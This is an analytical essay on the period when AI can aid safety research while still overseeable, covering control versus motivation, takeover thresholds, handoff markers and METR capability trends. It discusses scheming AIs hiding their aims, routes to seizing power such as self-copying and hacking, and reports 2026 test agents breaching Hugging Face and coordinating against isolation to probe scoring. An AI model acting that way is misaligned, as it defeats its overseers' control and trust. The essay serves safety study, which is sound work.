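# Using the period when AI is useful and can still be overseen: which jobs to do, and in what order

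## The period in question and why time in it is scarce

AI development may include a period, here called the window, when AI can greatly help reduce AI risk and people can still oversee it. During the window, AI systems could do much of the research on making AI safe, while people could still check that research and correct or stop the systems that produce it. Some researchers on AI risk treat the window as a limited resource and ask how best to use it. It ends with the arrival of successors, which are later AI systems that are more capable and harder or impossible to oversee. Most of this literature focuses on the risk of loss of control, in which AI systems gain power that nobody meant them to have and people cannot take it back. Much of the work to prevent this is part of alignment, the effort to make AI systems want and do what their developers intend.

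Time in this period is scarce because the same AI can be used for safety research and for building more capable successors. A system that can design and run an experiment on detecting lies in a language model can very likely also design and run one on training a stronger language model. Both experiments need chips, and a month of chips used on the stronger model can't be used for safety work. Training that model also brings the successors nearer, so the developer has fewer months left for the safety work it put off. A somewhat stronger model may also be a better safety researcher, which would offset some of this loss.

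A developer could lengthen this period by building nothing more capable for a while. How long it can pause depends on its lead time, the time a less careful rival would need to catch up with a developer or country that had paused. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans by the political will behind them, and plans with less political will have less lead time. Strong international cooperation might give ten years, a lead secured by the US government one to three years, and a single leading company's head start two to nine months.

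### Two reasons an AI may be safe to use

Scheming makes AI harder to oversee because developers can't read a scheming AI's aims off its behaviour. Such an AI hides aims of its own and behaves well for as long as good behaviour serves them. Money, computing power and freedom from shutdown help with almost any goal, and this is the usual explanation of why an AI would want power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), finds this explanation too loose, because power can be useful to an AI without being worth the attempt to seize it. One has to compare the AI's best way of going rogue with its best alternative, taking into account the odds of success, how bad failure would be, what the AI would have to do along the way, and how content it would be to carry on with its job.

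A developer can work on either side of that comparison. Carlsmith uses "option control" to mean shaping what an AI can do and "motivation control" to mean shaping what it would choose. Societies use both to prevent theft, through locks and upbringing. He thinks writing on alignment has focused too much on the extremes, where either option control or motivation control must be perfect.

So an AI may be safe to use because it has no option to take power, or because it has the option and would not use it. Suppose a company worries that its AI could copy itself onto outside computers. If every such attempt would fail, the company does not need to know what the AI wants. If an attempt could succeed and the company is relying on the AI not wanting to make one, the company has what Carlsmith calls "vulnerability to motivations". A company can test its security by having people or other AIs attack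 it as hard as they can. It is much harder to test what an AI would do with a real chance at power, because a schemer would behave well in any test it recognised.

The window depends mainly on AIs not having the option to disempower humanity. Whether they have it depends in turn on countermeasures, meaning everything that limits what an AI could achieve if it acted against people's wishes, such as monitoring and security. Carlsmith calls the range of capability where AIs can help greatly but still lack this option the "sweet spot". He doubts that countermeasures alone will hold up to superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people across the board, so anyone who builds it will probably have to rely at least partly on its motives.

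An AI that can do no harm may still do no useful work, because elicitation, which means getting an AI to do a task as well as it can, may fail. A scheming AI might hold back good research or slip errors into it. But elicitation can also fail with an AI that hides nothing, because the people who train it cannot tell good research from bad and so reward both. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that research agents with no intention to sabotage could still leave developers with safety assessments that look compelling and are badly wrong. Many alignment tasks lack clear criteria, and people make systematic errors in judging them. The amount of AI research in the window therefore matters less than the amount of usable work, meaning AI work that someone has checked well enough to rely on.

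Handoff is the point at which people decide to leave the building of successors and the main strategic decisions to AI. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes AIs that do virtually all of the development work, make the strategic choices and manage outside risks. It recommends that people who plan to hand off at all do so to AIs only slightly more capable than the work requires. Letting AI do most of the research is not in itself handoff. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith points out that people could let a fully automated research process run, evaluate the results as they come out, and step in only when they find a problem. The period can also end without any decision to hand off, if a developer builds successors that it turns out to be unable to oversee.

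### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith developed a simple model in his third and fourth essays that helps explain the competition for AI's time. Each developer has a capability frontier, the highest level of AI capability it has reached, and a safety range, the capability levels it can build and use safely with its present methods. Carlsmith writes in the third essay that the main task is to keep the frontier inside the range.

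Two feedback loops act on the frontier and the range. In the AI capabilities loop, more capable AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable, so the frontier moves out faster and faster. In the AI safety loop, a developer takes AI that it can already use safely and has it work on how to handle more capable AI. If the work succeeds, the developer can safely use a stronger system for the next round. In the fourth essay, Carlsmith says the safety loop can succeed either by outpacing the capabilities loop, which means widening the range ahead of the frontier, or by restraining the capabilities loop, which holds the frontier back.

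Carlsmith's argument for using AI on safety at all starts from the speed of the capabilities loop, in which AI does research on building stronger AI. If AI does most of that research while safety research still depends on people, who are few and slow by comparison, the most capable systems will soon leave the range where AI is useful and can still be overseen, unless developers hold back for a long time. He doubts they will. The argument is weaker if alignment turns out to need little work, or if AI progress stays slow enough for people to keep up. Carlsmith grants that both are possible but doesn't want to rely on either. He also worries that AI may gain the skills needed for safety work much later than the skills needed for building stronger AI, which would give the capabilities loop a head start.

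The safety loop has to strengthen three things, which Carlsmith calls security factors:

- **Safety progress** is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. It widens the range. AI can contribute by doing alignment research, and also by hardening the world outside the laboratory, for instance by finding and closing the holes in ordinary software that a rogue AI would exploit.
- **Risk evaluation** is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step in development would be. AI can design and run tests of other AI systems, help to assess the case for calling a system safe, and make forecasts, which have the advantage that events eventually show whether they were right.
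- **Capability restraint** is the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Here AI might help rivals to find a deal that both prefer to racing, or design ways to verify that each side keeps its word.

Carlsmith compares the task to an expedition through a dark cave where patches of slime give off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, which represents safety progress, and a weak flashlight that shows some of it, which represents risk evaluation. They can also stand still until the way is clear, which represents capability restraint. None of these is much use alone. Explorers who stand still without using the lamp get no closer to the far end, and without a flashlight they won't know where to point even an excellent lamp.

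Restraint also limits safety work in this model. While frontier capabilities aren't advancing, the safety loop gets no stronger AI to work with, so the feedback stalls and progress depends on what existing systems can do. The capability level at which a developer stops therefore matters, as well as how long it stops.

The model is crude. Capability is not one number, and each developer has its own frontier and range, so one careful developer does not make the world safe. A commenter on the fourth essay objected that its categories fit the current debate about AI better than they fit future AI, and that "safety range" doesn't distinguish what a company could build safely if it did everything right from what it could build safely given how companies really behave. Carlsmith replied that he had traded detail for simplicity and did not regret it. The objection about the range has some force for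 planning, because a company that works out its range from its best methods on paper will think it has more time than it does.

### How the idea developed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about AI for two decades, proposed an early version of the idea that people should use the first powerful AI to make the world safer against later AI. Its writers looked for a "pivotal act", a single task that would permanently change the situation, such as preventing anyone else from building dangerous AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, wrote that he would accept an AI that carried out such a task with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, which suggests how poor he thought the alternatives were. Carlsmith objects that the search for one act is misleading, because many modest contributions by different people and systems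 could bring the same improvement. MIRI's leaders have since moved further from the idea of using AI this way. By January 2024 they held that humanity should find ways to make people smarter before attempting technical alignment.

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, described an imagined company, Magma, that has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. Anyone else is likely to need between six months and two years to deploy something comparable. Magma may lose control of its own AI if it goes ahead, but if it waits, a less careful company may lose control instead. In Karnofsky's scenario, Magma spends its time aligning its systems, protecting them from theft and making deals with other companies. Later it also uses AI that it has reason to trust to reduce the danger from everyone else's AI. The period of six months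 to two years is Magma's head start, and the whole course of events could take longer. The scenario is also optimistic, since it assumes that both Magma and an international agency that monitors AI projects are well-intentioned and competent.

In March 2022, Jan Leike proposed a narrower goal in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He called it a "minimal viable product for alignment", meaning an AI aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable AI. Instead of solving the whole problem themselves, people would have to recognise good solutions, which Leike thought was often easier than inventing them. A laboratory short of researchers could then use computing power to do more research. But day-to-day alignment research resembles other machine learning research, so Leike thought that by the time AI could do much of it, AI would probably also be speeding up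 the building of stronger systems.

The following year, OpenAI, where Leike led the alignment team, turned this idea into a programme. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, that would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up the automated researcher's work. The team gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems, and OpenAI promised the effort a fifth of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement.

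The team lasted less than one year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. OpenAI said it would integrate the team's work more deeply with its other research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said that the team never got anything close to the promised 20% and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One of them added that nobody had settled whether the team would get an equal share each year or most of it in the fourth year. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, but Leike also complained publicly about a shortage of computing power, which agrees with the sources' account.

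The episode is discouraging evidence about whether a developer will keep chips aside for safety once it also wants them for its products. It doesn't test whether an automated alignment researcher would work, because the AI of 2023 was far from being one.

After the team ended, Carlsmith's 2025 essays extended its idea from alignment research to all three security factors. They also added an argument for starting with Leike's product, an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. The argument is that building this AI is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who could build the superintelligence directly could also build the researcher, and would then have its help with the rest. The researcher may still not be enough, because a developer might get it too late or give it too few chips. Carlsmith admits that he has no clever remedy for these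 practical failures beyond making the time and doing the work. In 2026, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* described automating alignment research as a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence, but argued that it may fail.

How a developer or a government should divide the window depends on when it opens and closes, how long it lasts, how much usable work fits into it, which jobs people must finish before it closes, and in what order they do them. A change in one alters the others. Better countermeasures keep the window open for more months, but the extra months yield little usable work if too few people are available to check it. When there are few months, jobs that cannot wait should come before jobs that can be left to later, better AI with little loss.

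## What opens the window and what closes it

The window opens when AI becomes able to radically improve safety work, and it closes when AI becomes able to disempower humanity despite people's countermeasures. These boundaries are levels of capability, so dating them requires an estimate of how fast AI is advancing.

Carlsmith's "sweet spot" lies between them. In his full definition, AIs there could radically improve the three security factors if the people in charge managed to elicit those abilities. An AI lacks the option of disempowering humanity, in his sense, if any attempt would have at most a trivial chance of success. It can also lack that option because it isn't the kind of system that plans towards long-term goals.

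The window opens gradually as AI becomes more useful, and Carlsmith thinks people should use it for safety as much as they can at every stage. The sweet spot is also more dangerous than the time before it, because AIs are then close to being able to take power, and perhaps only the countermeasures stop them.

### After the closing boundary

Once AIs have the option of disempowering people, safety depends on their choosing not to. Carlsmith calls this period the "spicy zone". AI can still do safety work then, but only if developers have learnt enough about shaping its motives, and they have to keep learning as AI becomes more capable.

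The danger in this zone grows as AIs gain more and easier routes to power, and as taking power requires fewer AIs and less coordination. An AI's inhibitions may rule out some routes, but they are less likely to rule out all of them when there are many. If success is nearly certain, even an AI with little ambition may find the attempt worthwhile. Carlsmith complains that arguments about AI risk too often assume the extreme case, in which AIs could take over very easily and in many ways.

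So a developer just past the boundary may still get good work from its AI, but testing its security is no longer enough to establish safety.

### Different jobs, different windows

AI may become useful for some jobs well before others. Carlsmith suggests that AI might need less capability to help rivals coordinate than to do alignment research. In his essay on automating alignment research, he also expects AI to be easier to use for experimental work, which people can evaluate much as they evaluate other sciences, than for conceptual work, which they must evaluate mostly by thinking it through.

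When the window closes also depends on the job, because some jobs give an AI more access to power. AI that runs experiments on small models needs little access to the outside world, but AI that helps enforce limits on AI development might have to hack into dangerous projects or work inside the armed forces. Carlsmith calls this one of the scariest uses he discusses. In a draft roadmap for AI companies, Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen add that AI may become very useful for military, surveillance and hacking work only well after it has begun to speed up research greatly. The window for such jobs could therefore open late and close early, or there could be no window at all.

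Better countermeasures raise the level of capability at which the window closes. For example, an AI might be skilled enough at hacking to seize outside computers and run copies of itself on them. If people repair the weaknesses it would exploit, only a more skilled AI could do this. AI can do much of the repair work. Carlsmith mentions mathematical proofs that software is secure, tools that detect attempts at manipulation, and cheap, fast diagnostic tests in case a rogue AI releases a disease. He also notes that competition from ordinary AIs would leave less easy money for a rogue AI to make, although he doubts that safety efforts should focus on this.

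A commenter on the essay noticed that nearly all of its examples of AI helping with alignment limit what other AIs can do, and only one or two address their motivations. But Carlsmith expects limits on AIs' options to fail at extreme levels of capability. Work on countermeasures therefore lengthens the window without preparing for what comes after it, and a developer that puts all its AI labour into them could reach the end of the window later and still have no reason to trust its AI.

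### The roadmap's markers

Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap gives more specific markers for these boundaries. It is meant for a careful company that leads its rivals by one to twelve months. Greenblatt and Larsen call it very rough and say takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even for a company that follows it, because the company would have so little time and so few resources for safety.

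They consider the window open once AI either speeds up the labour in AI research more than threefold or can do virtually all of the job that a fairly senior research engineer at the company would have done remotely in early 2025. Below this level, they think, AI is too weak to transform safety work or pose a major threat to humanity's survival. Around this level, AI becomes very useful for safety and scheming becomes a serious concern.

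A threefold speed-up in labour does not mean that AI progress triples. Research also needs chips, and an engineer who writes code three times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to run. Safety research probably gains less than AI research in general, because its results are harder to check. In one estimate, Greenblatt takes the speed-up of AI research labour and raises it to the power of 0.6 to get the speed-up of safety research:

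safety speed-up = (AI research speed-up)^0.6

At the opening marker, this makes safety research 3^0.6, or about 1.9, times as fast. When AI research labour goes fifteen times as fast, the roadmap's figure for AI that outperforms people at coding, safety research goes about five times as fast. The exponent is a guess, but with any exponent below one, the gap between the two kinds of research widens as AI improves.

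The roadmap has two further markers that bear on how the window ends. One is "Min-H", for minimum handoff, the lowest level of general capability at which handoff could work. AI at this level can automate both AI research and the continuing technical work on safety, perhaps after its developers have improved some narrow skills. It is not necessarily aligned, and could be scheming. Larsen's 80 per cent range for how much AI would speed up AI research by then is five to a hundred times. The range is so wide partly because handoff may require conceptual research, which AI is relatively bad at. In that case, AI could become extremely fast at building stronger AI before it was good enough at conceptual work for handoff.

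"Max-C", for maximum controllable, is the highest capability at which oversight still works. Above it, either the AI could defeat the safeguards or the safeguards would be too burdensome to justify for the work they made possible. Carlsmith's definition mentions only what AIs are able to do, but a window could also close because oversight had become too burdensome, even if it would still have worked.

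Greenblatt and Larsen expect Max-C to lie above Min-H, but they are unsure. If they are right, people could for a while oversee AIs that are capable enough for handoff, and could study them before deciding whether to hand over. If Max-C is below Min-H, oversight fails before any AI is fit for handoff. A company would then have to stop before oversight fails and find another way forward, or continue with AI that it could neither oversee nor safely leave in charge.

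### Why there might be no usable window

Some people think that by the time AI can radically improve safety work, it will also be able to disempower humanity despite any countermeasures. That ability might even come earlier, in which case the window would close before it opened. Carlsmith quotes critics who say that using AI to solve alignment has an "ordering error", because people would need aligned AI before they could safely use it for this.

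Carlsmith replies that an AI able to cause a loss of control could probably also do alignment research as well as the best human experts. A rogue AI would eventually have to solve alignment for itself, because it would also want to build successors that share its aims. So he thinks someone will probably have AI that can help with this research for some time before any loss of control.

This is a good answer to the claim that the boundaries are reversed, but a weaker one to the claim that they coincide, because both abilities could still arrive at nearly the same time. Showing that there is a gap also requires a reason to think that taking power takes more than research skill. One plausible reason is that an AI that wants to take over needs computers, money and a way to survive people's attempts to stop it, and research skill doesn't directly provide any of these.

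Carlsmith also argues that the first AIs capable of excellent alignment research may not be schemers. In 2025, he thought it quite unlikely that current models were scheming, and if the first AI able to do this research comes soon, developers will probably build it by similar methods. The research also may not require long-term goals, since an AI can run an experiment on a language model without caring what the field achieves in ten years. Some people he has talked to believe that any AI doing serious science at the level of top experts would scheme by default. He points out that this view implies strict limits on how much science AI can do without scheming, and that experience could prove it wrong.

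But an AI that could take power and is safe only because it doesn't want to is already in the spicy zone. In this part of his reply, Carlsmith is therefore defending the use of AI outside the sweet spot. That may still be the best plan available, but it needs much better evidence about the AI's motives.

Another worry is that AI will cross the gap between the boundaries too fast for anyone to benefit. If the boundaries lie a distance *d* apart on some scale of capability and the frontier advances at a speed *v*, the window lasts about *d*/*v*. The speed is unlikely to stay constant, because AI that can radically improve safety research can very likely also speed up the building of its successors. The frontier would then accelerate just when developers wanted to use the window, and estimates based on doubling times measured before it opened would overstate how long it lasts.

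Developers can increase *d* through better countermeasures or reduce *v* through restraint, so the worry depends partly on what people decide to do. Carlsmith doesn't claim that they will decide well. He says that racing to the edge while promising to brake at the last second deserves scepticism as a strategy, because the race builds its own momentum.

The window may also be long but yield little, because people can't elicit good safety work from AI that is capable of it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes in detail how this could happen without any scheming. In the plan it examines, research agents must produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation of AI is not scheming. The developer can go ahead only if the estimate is well calibrated and shows a low risk. But nobody can directly measure the alignment of a sufficiently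 advanced AI, so the assessment must rely on indirect evidence. Even if all of that evidence is correct, the agents may combine it wrongly and be overconfident.

Carlsmith expects a lot of money to go into telling good AI work from bad, because companies that want AI to do biology or engineering need this too. He doubts that this will be enough. Mistakes in other fields may matter less, so companies may accept methods there that are too weak for alignment. AI may also transform its own development before it transforms the other sciences, and then the commercial solutions would come too late. He mainly proposes starting with experimental alignment research, where people can check results against reality, and using it to find better ways to evaluate conceptual alignment research.

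I find no single reply that disposes of all three worries.

A developer might also fail to recognise that it has a usable window. Carlsmith credits Catherine Brewer with the worry that it will be too hard to tell when AI is in the sweet spot. A developer that recognises the opening too late loses months of possible safety work, and one that recognises the closing too late keeps relying on countermeasures that no longer work.

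### One scale or several

All of this treats capability as a single quantity. John Wentworth, the commenter who objected to Carlsmith's "safety range", called that an obvious oversimplification, but a reasonable one for a toy model. He was more critical of treating the frontier and the safety range as targets that developers can work on separately, because most of what developers do affects both.

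Measuring AI capability on a single scale matters more for the window's boundaries than Wentworth's mild words suggest, because the opening and closing depend on different things. The opening depends on skill at research, including research that is hard to check, while the closing depends on skills such as hacking and persuasion and on how much access people give the AI. If AI became excellent at hacking while remaining poor at conceptual research, the window for some jobs could close before it had opened. The window could be wide if AI instead became an excellent researcher with little ability to act in the world. Developers can influence to some extent which skills advance faster through what they train AI to do.

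Carlsmith left such complications out for simplicity, but still finds it natural to think of risk as rising with frontier capability, and of safety methods as having to keep up. That is a fair defence of the model as a way to organise the problem. However, a company cannot use the model to determine its own position from a single score, and would do better to estimate the window's boundaries separately for each job and each route to power.

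### Where safety may cost most

The most dangerous point may come after the window closes. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt has argued that the "safety tax", which is how much people have to invest in safety to stay safe at a given level of capability, peaks later, when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent.

His argument starts from the idea that AI, unlike technologies such as solar panels, may help people do more research and negotiate treaties. So the AI that people have at one stage changes how hard the next stage is. Staying safe gets harder if AI automates the building of stronger systems before it automates safety research, and easier if safety research comes first.

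He then argues that the harm would be small for AI about as capable as a person, because such AI has few ways to threaten humanity's survival. It would struggle to build its own power base. It could work with criminals, but it might not do better than criminals who already use AI. To become a leading AI developer in secret, it would need vast computing power and something like a large organisation that nobody noticed. It might instead try to steer a laboratory from within, but the laboratory has far more physical power and can look for signs of this, so the AI would need an overwhelming advantage in information. These points also help to answer the claim that the window's boundaries coincide, because they suggest that an AI able to do research as well as a person is still far from being able to take over.

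Cotton-Barratt expects that making AI safe will again take little extra effort for strong superintelligence. It should in principle be possible to design a mind whose thinking is useful and safe without constant supervision. By then, less advanced AI would have worked out much of the theory, and developers would have had a lot of practice aligning dangerous systems. A new method of building AI could make some of that practice obsolete, though probably not all of it.

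Before superintelligence, he argues, people's ability to automate different fields advances at human speed, so no field can get far ahead of the others. Strong superintelligence could probably automate every field, and progress in each would depend on how people divided the computing power. Between these two stages, AI may be superhuman in some fields and unable to do comparable work in others. This unevenness could favour either safety or capabilities research, but capabilities research has better metrics, which makes it easier to automate early, and good alignment work may also require philosophical judgement that capabilities research doesn't need. He also expects people to understand the dangers better by the time strong superintelligence arrives, which would make it easier to agree on devoting resources to safety.

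Cotton-Barratt says he isn't very confident in this picture. A commenter doubted that superintelligence would be philosophically competent by default, and put the chance at 30 or 40 per cent even if it was trying to do what people wanted. Cotton-Barratt replied that he thought a weaker form of competence, skill at complex questions with empirical answers that nobody can yet test, would help to keep later systems aligned.

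The premise about strong superintelligence seems the most doubtful. It assumes that the moderately superintelligent AIs that work out the theory are trustworthy, but whether they are is the question people face at the peak. If they aren't, a theory of safe minds might exist but go unused. The premise about human-level AI is better supported, but it depends on laboratories watching for AI that steers them from within. If Cotton-Barratt is broadly right, the effort that safety requires will still be rising when the window closes, and safety work done in the window has to prepare for that.

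### The boundaries in 2026

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. Several internal teams have stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems, because agents now handle much of that work.

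OpenAI also reported 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It is therefore different from the threefold speed-up in Greenblatt and Larsen's marker. An agent may spend a day on something that no researcher would have thought worth a day, or that a person then has to redo. OpenAI writes that the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with these metrics, because AI research has many other bottlenecks.

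The intern doesn't clearly meet the marker's other test either, which is doing virtually all of a senior research engineer's job. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic reported in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. If that refers to overall progress, it doesn't quite rule out a threefold speed-up in labour, since chips could be holding progress back. But neither company has shown that AI has reached the roadmap's opening marker. Even so, the window may already be partly open for well-defined experiments that people can check.

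Evidence about what closes the window comes mainly from failures. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents whose hacking ability OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to its technical report of August 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

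The attack falls far short of disempowering humanity, and METR's account of the motive doesn't suggest a bid for power. But the attack bears on two things that determine where the window closes. Countermeasures that should have contained the agents failed, and OpenAI didn't find out that its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended. The agents also coordinated in large numbers, and the need for many AIs to cooperate is less of an obstacle to a takeover if they cooperate readily. OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards.

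OpenAI has also said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is harder to monitor. When people can see less of an AI's reasoning, their countermeasures are weaker at any given level of capability, so the window closes at a lower level of capability, closer to the frontier. Companies have several ways to count the research that AI does for them, but no comparable measure of how close it is to being able to take power. An incident like the one in July can show that the countermeasures are worse than a company believed, but a few months without an incident can't show that they are good enough, because the AI may not have tried anything that would test them.

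## How long the window may last

The window lasts as long as AI takes to cross the distance between its boundaries, plus any time that developers buy by slowing down:

length of the window = distance between the boundaries / speed of progress + time bought by slowing

One way to estimate how long the window may last is to use task length. METR measures AI by how long the tasks it can do would take a skilled person, and that length has been doubling every few months. Suppose the window closes when AI can do tasks sixteen times as long as it could when the window opened, which is four doublings. The window then lasts 16 months if each doubling takes four months, or 28 months if each takes seven. A developer that is able to pause for six months during the window can add six months to either figure.

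Nobody knows whether the real distance is four doublings. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has had trouble with the easier question of what task length would correspond to an "automated coder". This is AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. In the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that the corresponding length is unclear and that perhaps no finite length would be enough.

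Their estimates have also moved a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had cut the task length he thought necessary from three years of human work to one, because a new model had impressed him. That change removed about 1.6 doublings, or more than six months at four months per doubling. The point at which the window closes must be harder to estimate than this task length, since it also depends on countermeasures and on skills such as persuasion, which METR's software tasks don't measure.

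### How fast AI is advancing

METR's main figure is the 50% time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which an AI should succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR gives people and AIs the same software tasks, fits a curve to each AI's success rate as the tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

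For several years the horizon doubled about every seven months. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, the doubling time since 2024 came out at 89 days. At that rate, four doublings take just under a year. After looking at the same data, Kokotajlo settled on a doubling time of four months, and Eli Lifland, who also leads the AI Futures forecasts, settled on four and a half.

The latest horizon estimates are much less certain than the trend. To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it can do, and the best models now fail very few of METR's tasks. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR treats any estimate above 16 hours from that set of tasks as unreliable. It had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks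 and estimated the times for the rest.

How much these problems matter depends on what the figures are used for. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The formula for the window's length uses the doubling time, so that estimate is fairly robust to these errors. Estimates of where AI stands now are less reliable, since a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months at the faster rate. ErnestScribbler couldn't test one possible bias in the doubling time, which would arise if METR's harder tasks had gone to more skilled people.

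Counting in doublings also assumes that they are all equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Lee's figures suggest that this easier stretch does not explain the trend's speed, because the horizon grew faster after it. The horizon went from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, doubling about every six months. From then until Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it doubled about every three and a half months.

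Some critics reject the measure. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR has acknowledged that the tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents and rarely penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace human workers.

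METR has measured time horizons of 12 hours and more, and OpenAI's records of its own research allow a partial check on them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. An agent that succeeds on just under half of two-to-four-hour tasks has a horizon far shorter than 12 hours.

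In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that forecasters have greatly overestimated both the level and the growth of AI's abilities in real work. He is clearly right about the level, but the growth is harder to judge. In October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length they could handle at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam looks at the length they can handle with 80% success, which grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Both can be true if agents are improving quickly at getting long tasks right sometimes but slowly at getting them right nearly always, which is what's needed for work that people can't easily check.

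METR's 20 November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), tested models on much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities kept growing exponentially, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) recounts, but AI lagged on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI may therefore become useful for conceptual safety research late, while frontier capabilities keep advancing as fast as coding ability does. The window for that research would then be shorter than a single doubling time suggests.

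At least one ability that affects when the window closes is growing slowly. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how well models do without writing out their reasoning. GPT-5.5 and similar models managed questions that take people about three minutes, and that length has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. If an AI must write out its reasoning to plan anything long, its overseers can read the plan. As long as models still need to do this, reading their reasoning could remain a useful check for longer than the four-month doubling implies, though it won't help if the AI writes in a form that people can't follow.

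### Whether progress is feeding on itself

Every figure so far comes from a period when people did most of AI research. If AI takes over more of it, the capabilities loop will get stronger. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that each round of the loop leaves less time to check a model before it helps to build its successor. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, a common name for this loop.)

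The best evidence that this has begun comes from Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, studying internal test scores, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

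The main public evidence is a faster rise in benchmark scores. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research institute Epoch AI created to combine many benchmarks. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

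Four-fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so on these figures AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. AI must speed up research labour by more than that, since chips also limit progress. If progress rose only with the square root of research labour, for instance, the speed-up in labour would have to be almost threefold. That would put Anthropic close to the threefold speed-up that Greenblatt and Larsen use to mark the window's opening, and part of the window might already be over.

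The estimate has several weaknesses:

- It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.
- METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would flatter the later figures. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists both of these among METR's own caveats.
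- Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. METR takes no money from AI companies but depends on them for access.

Employees' own estimates are higher still. In informal polls, those who used Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about twelve times as productive. METR gave this very little weight, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

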